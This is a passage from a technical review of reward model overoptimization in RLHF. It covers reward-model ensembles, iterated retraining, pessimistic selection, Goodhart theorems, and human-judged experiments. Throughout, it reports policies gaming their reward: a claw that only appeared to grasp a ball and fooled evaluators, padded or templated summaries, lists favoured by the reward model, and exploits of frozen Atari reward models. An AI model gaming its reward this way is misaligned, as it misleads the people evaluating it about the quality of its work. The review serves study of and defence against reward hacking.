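The theorem also doesn't imply a decline. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, the team constructs an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. For that proxy, the expected gold score always equals the expected proxy score, so optimizing it harder may stop raising the gold score but cannot lower it on average.

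A shortage of information alone therefore makes the gold score plateau. The gold score falls only if the reward model gives some responses higher scores than its data justify and optimization finds those responses. Most proposed remedies are meant either to lower these unjustified scores or to limit how much the policy can gain from them.

### Ensembles of reward models

One way to detect an unjustified score is to train several reward models and check whether they agree. Coste and colleagues used five that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

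Averaging the reward models' scores offers little protection because one model with a large enough error can still determine which answer ranks higher. Suppose four of the five models give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give a good answer 1.5. The bad answer then has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. Using the lowest score instead puts the good answer ahead, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts the good answer ahead, because the bad answer's scores have a variance of 4, which lowers its result to 0, while the good answer stays at 1.5.

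The results matched this reasoning. With clean labels, all three methods avoided overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and improved the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single reward model. When the team mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, the improvement was as high as 75%. Averaging then led to overoptimization, but the two conservative methods still avoided it.

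Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative ensembles reduced it but did not eliminate it. With a penalty weight of 0.01, they prevented it throughout 3,000 training steps. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large, which is why using the penalty alone reduced performance so much. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from its first four reward models.

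Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for versions that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. In that setup, a single reward model with three output layers did about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later designs that average the weights of several reward models or route each answer to specialized parts of one large model.

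The ensembles in these experiments learned from a synthetic judge. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) used human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would share its mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then made five reward models from each version, or 25 per size.

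The reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test comparisons. The largest summarization models, with 3 billion parameters, chose the preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The reward models differed much more when each had to pick the best of 16 responses. Two models built on different pretrained versions chose different responses more than half the time. Models that shared a pretrained version agreed more often, but they overrated each other's choices.

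An ensemble should therefore work better if its members come from different pretrained versions, and results from best-of-n summarization supported this. Responses chosen by such an ensemble beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pretrained version and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged the responses.

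Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles built on different pretrained versions. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on the preference data, and its scores showed more overoptimization than the first judge's. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the proxies apparently misses some of the errors it shares with them.

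Eisenstein and colleagues then found several errors that even the more diverse ensembles missed. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but training made summaries twice as long, with much longer passages copied from the original post. When the team rewarded factual accuracy instead, the policy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers.

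In all these cases, every reward model in the ensemble gave the habit a high score, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Ensembles are reasonably good at showing uncertainty about responses that resemble their training data. On responses far from that data, the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If they all score a response too high, taking the lowest score does not fix the error.

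The policies that learned these habits were small. The summaries came from a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the dialogue came from the smallest version of PaLM 2. Nothing about the lists or the padding suggests that either policy understood how the reward models worked. Ensembles remove errors specific to one reward model but not errors that the reward models share.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

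A more direct way to correct shared errors is to collect new comparisons on the responses the policy now writes, retrain the reward model on them, and continue. This is iterated RLHF, and it is common in industry. Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for it from their reinforcement learning law. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round then contributes

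(d/k)(a − b log(d/k))

and k rounds together give

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Over the same distance d, a policy trained in k rounds, with the reward model retrained between rounds, gains b d log k more than a policy trained in a single round. This is because the gain per unit of distance declines as a policy moves away from the data its reward model was trained on, and each retraining resets that decline. Retraining does not change the a term, so it does not reduce ordinary random error in the scores.

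With the earlier invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, splitting the distance at which a single round peaks into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. The formula also implies that with k rounds, the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs are both k times as large, so four rounds could reach a gain of 7.2. That seems too optimistic, because the derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

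Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the first systematic experiment on overoptimization across repeated rounds of RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy for four rounds against proxy reward models with 70 million parameters or, in some runs, 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.

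Retraining helped. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from where it started, and it ended below the starting policy's score. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Some of that advantage comes from having more data, but reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than those of the first round.

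The improvement faded after about three rounds, and every variant Wolf and colleagues tried still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth. The average proxy and gold scores drew closer from round to round, but averages can hide errors in the highest scores. The full distributions of proxy and gold scores still moved apart at large distances in every round.

Results also depended on which policy each round started from. The most reliable choice was to restart from the original policy with the improved reward model. Policies carried over from the previous round could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Mixing the weights of the old and new policies worked better, but could not recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

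This is only a loose test of the 2022 formula. If the benefit grows with log k, each round should add less than the one before, as happened here. But the formula describes a policy that continues training from where the previous round stopped, and the variant that did this failed. It probably failed because Wolf and colleagues let each round run well past its peak, whereas the large predicted gains require every round to stop near its peak. The variant that worked best starts over each round, so its distances do not add up.

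Retraining the reward model delays overoptimization and makes it much milder, but it requires a new batch of labels every round and depends on those labels being right. Human judges who like confident or flattering answers would approve of them in every round.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, looked for a remedy that needs neither new labels nor additional reward models. They first proved that best-of-n can fail even when the reward model is accurate on average. They measured accuracy by the mean squared error, ε², over the responses the policy normally generates. In the worst case, the gap between best-of-n and a good policy grows in proportion to √(n ε²), so drawing more samples makes the result worse.

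In an invented example, 89% of a policy's responses are mediocre, with a true value of 0.3, and 10% are good, with a true value of 0.9. The reward model scores all of these correctly. The remaining 1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them a perfect 1.0, so its average squared error is only 0.01. A single random response has an average true value of 0.36. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 responses raises the average to 0.68, because the sample usually includes a good response and seldom a worthless one. With 100 responses, the average falls to 0.33, slightly worse than a single random response, and with 500 it is almost zero.

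Huang and colleagues replace the rule "take the highest score" with a weighted draw. Each response gets the weight

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where β sets how cautious the method is and λ is a cutoff, chosen to make the average weight 1. Responses that score below the cutoff are never chosen. For the others, the weight is the factor by which the method raises their original probability. This factor has a maximum, so a response that was very rare to begin with stays fairly rare even if the reward model gives it a perfect score.

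In the example, setting β to 0.05 puts the cutoff at about 0.45. The good responses become 8.9 times as likely and the worthless ones 10.9 times as likely. The method then returns a good response 89% of the time and a worthless one 11% of the time, for an average value of 0.80, which is higher than best-of-n can reach with any number of samples. Drawing more samples does no harm, because it only makes the method's estimate of the cutoff more precise.

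This approach is called pessimism because it treats a high score on an unusual response as probably mistaken. It resists large changes more strongly than the usual KL penalty does. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its score, which can turn a one-in-a-million response into a common one. Under the pessimistic rule, the multiplier grows only in proportion to the score.

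Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the method's worst-case shortfall is within a constant factor of the smallest that any method could guarantee from the same samples and scores. The right β depends on how inaccurate the reward model is, which a developer usually does not know. Huang and colleagues also prove that for a fixed β, quality will not fall below a certain level however many samples the method draws, but the gold score can still decline toward that level from a higher one.

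The experiments covered school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). A program can check the answers to all of these, so the gold score is whether the answer is correct. The results below are for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model released in 2024, with 8,192 samples. They show the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking an unfiltered response.

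| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

The clearest case is GSM8K with the smallest reward model. Keeping the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers made Phi-3-Mini less accurate than keeping its first answer. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so selection alone caused the loss. The overoptimization pattern reported in 2022 therefore also appears with a newer policy, a publicly available reward model, and a gold score based on answer accuracy rather than another model's rating.

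Pessimism prevented that loss but hardly improved on an unfiltered answer, because the reward model's scores contained little useful information. With the better reward models, the two methods were often too close to separate statistically. The comparison also favors pessimism somewhat, because Huang and colleagues report the best of several values of β for pessimism but a single, very large n for best-of-n. They acknowledge that a developer who could find the right n would probably get similar results from best-of-n on these tasks. Pessimism's advantage is that it is much less sensitive to drawing too many samples.

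## Mathematical results on why selection alone is enough

Several mathematical results show how selection alone can make a policy's answers worse, as it did for Phi-3-Mini. They model a policy as a set of possible responses with a probability for each, and optimization as a rule that makes high-scoring responses more probable. The equations have no term for the policy's knowledge or goals, so any decline they predict must come from selecting on an imperfect score. Some kinds of error in the score only slow improvement, while others reverse it.

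### Three responses and an imperfect score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a simple example. A policy answers a prompt with response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that was preferred in the training comparisons but has no value to users. C has much more of this feature (1.0) than A (0.2) or B (0.3), so the proxy scores are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C.

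This reward model would look good in testing. If the policy writes two different responses, the better one gets the higher score about 92% of the time. Across the policy's responses, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88.

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales, so a smaller τ means more optimization pressure. Gans reports the starting point and the limit, and the formula gives the rows in between:

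| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.02 | 90% | under 1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

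At first, optimization mostly replaces B with A, because A scores much higher, and A is in fact better. Once B has almost disappeared, the only difference left is the small one between A and C, where the worse of the two scores higher.

A short calculation makes this precise. As 1/τ increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to

Cov(quality, proxy score)

where the covariance is taken over the responses that the current policy gives. Quality therefore rises as long as better responses tend to score higher among those the policy now produces, and it falls once they tend to score lower. The 0.88 correlation describes the starting policy, so it says little about what happens later. The average proxy score changes at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative, so it keeps rising throughout.

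Best-of-n has the same effect on these three responses. Average quality peaks at 0.84 with four or five samples. With 100 samples, C has an 87% chance of appearing at least once and being selected, and average quality drops to 0.47.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did. In Gans's example, quality peaks as τ falls to about 0.035, and overoptimization begins just below that value. Hacking by this definition begins later, once τ is below about 0.008.

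### Errors unrelated to quality

The example depends on the worst response having the most inflated score. Gans also derives a general formula for how optimization changes the mix of good and bad responses. If the spurious feature is equally common at every level of quality, it cancels out of the formula, and more optimization can only raise average quality.

Gao and colleagues analyze a similar case to work out what the regressional Goodhart effect would do by itself. Let X be a response's true quality and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Suppose that both follow bell curves and that the error is independent of quality. A response with proxy score s then has an expected quality of

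E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction of a high score that reflects real quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the fraction is two-thirds. With both averages at zero, the best-scoring of 10 responses has a score of about 1.9 and a quality of about 1.3, while the best-scoring of 1,000 has a score of about 4.0 and a quality of about 2.6. The gap between score and quality roughly doubles, so a developer who trusted the score would be more disappointed by the larger search, even though it found a better response.

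Since the fraction is always positive, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Even if the error had nine times the variance of quality, expected quality would rise by a tenth of every gain in score. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from errors of a different form or from another Goodhart effect.

The covariance rule leads to the same conclusion for training under a KL penalty. When the score is X + Z, the covariance between score and quality is

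Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)

If quality and error are independent, the second term is zero and quality cannot fall. Quality falls only if the reward model overrates bad responses relative to good ones by enough to outweigh the first term.

### Rare but enormous errors

Independent errors can still defeat optimization if a few of them are large enough. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, with a value of 1, and half are worthless. The reward model scores 99% of them correctly and adds a random amount between zero and a million to the other 1%, regardless of quality. A developer who accepts only responses that score at least 1 gets a good one 99% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 1,000 lowers this to 50%, the same as with no selection, because only an error can produce such a high score.

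Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their results depend on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of an error above a given size shrinks at least exponentially as that size increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of gains and losses in financial markets, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

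One theorem covers a developer who accepts only responses that the reward model scores above a cutoff. If the reward model's errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with it, average quality returns to its starting level as the cutoff rises. It cannot drop below that level, because when errors are independent, a good response is always at least as likely to pass as a bad one. The gains made at moderate cutoffs disappear, so this is a mild form of overoptimization. If the independent errors instead have very light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

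The paper's main result is about RLHF with a KL penalty. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then some policy reaches any average score one cares to name while staying within any KL divergence, however small. Suppose a developer wants to raise the average score by 10. One way is to give a response that scores over a million once in every 100,000 prompts and otherwise behave as before. The cost in KL is roughly

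(1/100,000) × log(new frequency / old frequency)

If the original chance of a score above t is 1/t³, responses scoring above a million appear once in 10¹⁸ draws. Raising their frequency to one in 100,000 requires a KL divergence from the original distribution of only about 0.0003 nats. If the original chance is e^(−t), these responses are so much rarer that raising them to the same frequency requires about 10 nats.

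A policy like this behaves almost exactly as it did before training, so its average quality stays close to the starting level as long as quality is light-tailed. The theorem shows that optimization can fail to raise quality, but not that it lowers it. It also shows only that such policies exist. Which policy training finds depends on the details, and Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together. They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent, and quality is light-tailed but has no upper bound.

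To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, called Starling. They used both models to score random strings, and Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous, but the other two looked like bell curves. They then used an algorithm designed for attacking language models to search for text that Starling would overrate. A policy that gave the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Both reward models therefore appeared to be light-tailed, although no search can cover more than a tiny part of all possible text.

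If these errors were also independent of quality, the theorems would rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails, though they mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. They also show that it is hard to replace independence with a weaker assumption. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model is exact for unusually good and unusually bad responses but makes large random errors on those in between. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Very high scores will still come almost entirely from middling responses, so average quality levels off as the cutoff rises.

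### Qualities that the score leaves out

A score's errors can depend on quality even when they aren't random. For example, a score that ignores something people care about will overrate every response that sacrifices it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case using a model of a human and a robot. The human cares about several attributes and always wants more of each, but resources are limited. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes.

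Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. With an invented starting point, optimization could proceed like this:

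| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early on, the system gains a lot of revenue and engagement for a small loss of diversity and well-being. This tradeoff steadily worsens, until the last step raises the proxy by only about 0.1 and removes two points of diversity and well-being.

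In this example the damage stops when the neglected attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually brings total value below any given level u. Their proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states of the world whose total value is at least u. Reducing a neglected attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a rewarded one raises the proxy score, so the new state's total value must be below u. The robot keeps increasing the proxy, so it must also end up below u.

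Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility falls under any optimization method, since they treat the robot as a black box that increases the proxy score. Their main condition is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute becomes less valuable, or takes more resources to increase, as there is more of it, and some further technical conditions are met.

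It is less clear how well the model describes a chatbot. A response has limited space and its reader has limited attention, so padding can crowd out substance. The model also seems to fit a result from Eisenstein and colleagues, in which a policy rewarded only for factual accuracy learned to leave numbers out of its summaries. Gao and colleagues compare their extremal Goodhart effect to this model, which they note produces very similar curves. But the theorem assumes optimization continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, and developers usually stop well before that. A real reward model is also more likely to give a quality too little weight than to ignore it completely.

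If the designers in the example watched all four attributes, they could stop at the best point or start rewarding diversity and well-being instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a human can keep making progress by repeatedly choosing the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, which resembles retraining a reward model between rounds of RLHF. This procedure works only if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than the human can respond. If the robot may waste resources, the only strategy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

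### How seldom a proxy is completely safe

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy would be safe to optimize by any method and to any extent. They call a proxy hackable with respect to the true reward if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Increasing the average of an unhackable proxy therefore never lowers the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because no set of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another and a lower true reward.

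The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else, so its average proxy and true rewards are both 0.5. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so its average proxy reward is 0.4 and its average true reward is 1.4. Switching from the second policy to the first would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

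Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include every way of acting at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that give all policies the same reward and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with weights set by the reward function. If two reward functions weight these frequencies differently enough to rank some policies differently, a small change to the frequencies can always raise one average and lower the other. Considering only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward does not prevent this. The result applies to language models because they choose their words at random.

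The theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, and optimization might never make that change. The definition of hackability also counts harmless disagreements, such as a policy with low proxy reward and very high true reward that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues make this point with the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. For any finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. They conclude that developers have to limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimization.

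*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses similar geometry to work out how much optimization is safe. It measures the difference between two reward functions as an angle. A developer who knows an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can calculate when to stop optimizing, before the true reward begins to fall. This rule is very cautious and may sacrifice real improvement, because most of the reward functions within that angle would still be increasing just past the stopping point. The bound is also hard to establish, because nobody can measure the true reward directly.

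### Low average error

A more practical hope is that a sufficiently accurate reward model will be safe enough. Best-of-n can fail even when the reward model is accurate on average, and Huang and colleagues show that every other method of selecting responses has limits too. Their bound depends on coverage, which measures how rare a good policy's responses are under the starting policy. If the ideal response appears in 1% of samples, a policy that always gives it has a coverage of 100. They prove that no method of selecting responses can guarantee a shortfall, compared with such a policy, smaller than

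¼ × √(coverage × ε²)

where ε² is again the reward model's mean squared error.

If quality runs from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is 0.01 and the coverage is 100, the unavoidable shortfall can be as large as 0.25. As in the earlier example of pessimistic selection, the reward model may be completely wrong about one response in a hundred. When that response gets a high score, the scores are not enough to determine whether it is excellent or worthless. Any selection method therefore risks either trusting the score of a worthless response or ignoring the score of an excellent one.

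The bound measures the distance from an ideal policy, so it shows that performance falls short of the ideal, not that it declines. The same paper's result about large n does show a decline.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects that squared error is the wrong measure for best-of-n, because doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not which response wins. The paper instead measures how well the reward model predicts which of two responses is better, and proves that best-of-n is optimal under this measure. This may explain why best-of-n works as well as it does in practice. The paper also proposes a modified version of best-of-n to reduce reward hacking. The optimality result does not make large searches safe. Gans's reward model was right about 92% of pairs, yet a search of 100 samples still did worse than taking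 one response at random.

### What overoptimization requires

Only some of these results prove that quality falls. Gans's example and the theorem about neglected attributes show it falling below its starting level, and the theorem about cutoffs shows earlier gains disappearing. In the examples where selection does harm, three conditions hold:

- The proxy score contains errors that favor worse responses, or errors so large that quality hardly affects which responses score highest.
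- The policy sometimes produces the responses that the reward model overrates.
- Selection is strong enough to make those responses common.

Removing any one of these conditions from Gans's example prevents the decline. If C's score were 0.60 instead of 0.64, A would win, and quality would rise toward 0.9. The same would happen if the policy never produced C. With τ at 0.05, C remains too rare to do much harm.

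None of the conditions requires the policy to know about the reward model, but the second depends partly on what the policy can do. A policy that cannot write a convincing false proof will never produce one for the reward model to overrate. A more capable policy could therefore produce new kinds of overrated responses, though it could also produce bad responses less often.

The amount of selection needed depends mainly on how rare the overrated responses are. If one appears with probability p, best-of-n needs about 1/p samples to find it, and a policy that always gives it is log(1/p) nats from the starting policy. For C, that is about 50 samples or 3.9 nats. A response that appears once in a million draws requires about a million samples, which few developers would pay for, but only 14 nats. Reinforcement learning can move the policy that far gradually, by making partly overrated responses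 more common and then building on them, so it can find errors that a best-of-n search of practical size would almost never encounter.

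## Experiments judged by people

In most of the experiments described so far, a larger reward model or an answer key decided which responses were good. When people decide, the proxy score can go wrong in two places. The reward model may mispredict what people will approve of, and people may approve of something bad. If score, approval and quality are all on the same scale, then for any response

score − quality = (score − approval) + (approval − quality)

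The first bracket is reward-model error and the second is evaluator error. Optimization can exploit either one, but they need different remedies.

Suppose evaluators compare a confident wrong answer with a cautious right one, and 60% of them choose the wrong one. With ten comparisons, the right answer has about a one-in-six chance of winning most of them. With 10,000 comparisons, the reward model will learn the evaluators' preference almost exactly, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means scoring the wrong answer about 0.4 higher. The extra labels remove almost all of the reward-model error, but they don't reduce the evaluator error. To do that, a developer has to change how people judge, for example by giving them more time or better instructions.

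### Game-playing and robot policies

Both errors appeared in the first experiments that combined human comparisons with modern reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. On the robot tasks, 700 choices were enough to train policies that nearly matched those trained on the true reward.

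The claw that only appeared to grasp a ball came from the same project. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes it as a policy tricking its evaluators, who could not judge depth from the video. The error was the evaluators', because a reward model that gave the claw a high score correctly predicted what people would approve of. More labels from the same camera angle would only have reinforced that score. The team fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to see.

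Reward-model error caused a different failure in Pong. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program made these comparisons using the game's real rewards, so they contained no errors. The policy still sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only part of the reward because it was trained only on comparisons of early play. The team concluded that they needed to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changed.

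In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them again from a program. They froze the reward models from their best runs and trained new policies against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. They found no lasting exploitation when the reward model kept learning from new comparisons, because the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as the policy began to use it often.

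That remedy requires an annotator who recognizes the exploit. The human contractors used by Ibarz and colleagues tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the policy got stuck repeating fruitless movements that looked like exploration. Fresh labels could not correct this because the contractors' preference had caused it. Human feedback did clearly worse than the program's feedback in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beamrider. Some of the difference came from disagreement about the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized dying, which the game score does not.

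These policies could represent very little. Ibarz and colleagues' policies received a few grayscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with the score blacked out, and chose among 18 actions. The network estimated how much reward each action would bring, but nothing in its input indicated where the reward came from or that anybody was comparing clips. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reports that Dario Amodei, one of the researchers on both projects, considered the 2017 results limited to very simple environments. That simplicity makes the results a poor guide to how often language models will fail in the same way, but it also rules out strategic capability as the explanation much more firmly than any experiment on a language model can.

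### Summaries that people rated

Human judges had also recorded the rise and fall of quality in a language model two years before Gao and colleagues measured it with a synthetic judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons. At moderate optimization strength, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples.

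To see how far they could optimize against a reward model, the team trained a series of policies against an earlier one, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Ratings improved at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, its predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences, which is the covariance rule's condition for decline.

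The summaries from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 were plainly badly written, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. A post about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer", followed by complaints and a plea for help. Summaries of posts on other subjects followed almost the same template. The reward model therefore scored these summaries wrongly, and the raters caught the errors.

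The raters were reliable partly because Stiennon and colleagues had dealt with evaluator error separately. In earlier work of this kind, labelers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. The team therefore gave its labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly gave them feedback. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

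Judging became harder as the summaries improved. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, two labelers agreed about 71% of the time. For the trained policy's summaries, they agreed about 60% of the time, with a margin of several points. The reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 70% to 62%. Agreement presumably fell partly because the summaries had become more similar in quality, but the drop still means that each new label on an optimized policy provides less information.

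The team also compared best-of-n search with reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached the same average proxy score, people rated their results about equally, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues later saw a broadly similar pattern with their synthetic judge.

### How much of the gain was length

The preference for longer answers is the best-studied example of a small human preference that a reward model exaggerates. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by asking people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary longer, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it equally often. When an edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher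 only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

Length explained only a modest part of their policies' success. After a statistical correction for length, people preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones around 65% of the time, down about 5 percentage points. But the team had restricted the task to short summaries, so the policy could not gain much by writing more.

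In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined tasks where answers had more room to get longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences and grouped the answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). If training had improved anything besides length, answers of a given length should score higher after training. If it had only made answers longer, the scores at each length would stay the same, and more answers would fall into the longer, higher-scoring groups.

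| Preferences | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human labels | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 98% |
| Stack Exchange, user votes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 47% |
| RLCD, generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 73% |

On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and almost all of the gain in reward came from writing more. Length accounted for a smaller share of the gain on Stack Exchange, probably in part because answers there were already close to the maximum length.

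Singhal and colleagues traced the exaggeration to how reward models learn. On most training comparisons, the reward model never became confident about which answer people had preferred. When it did become confident, the longer answer had usually won, and its confident mistakes were mostly cases where the longer answer had lost. Length only weakly predicts what people want, but it is easy to detect, and the reward model came to rely on it where it could not learn anything subtler.

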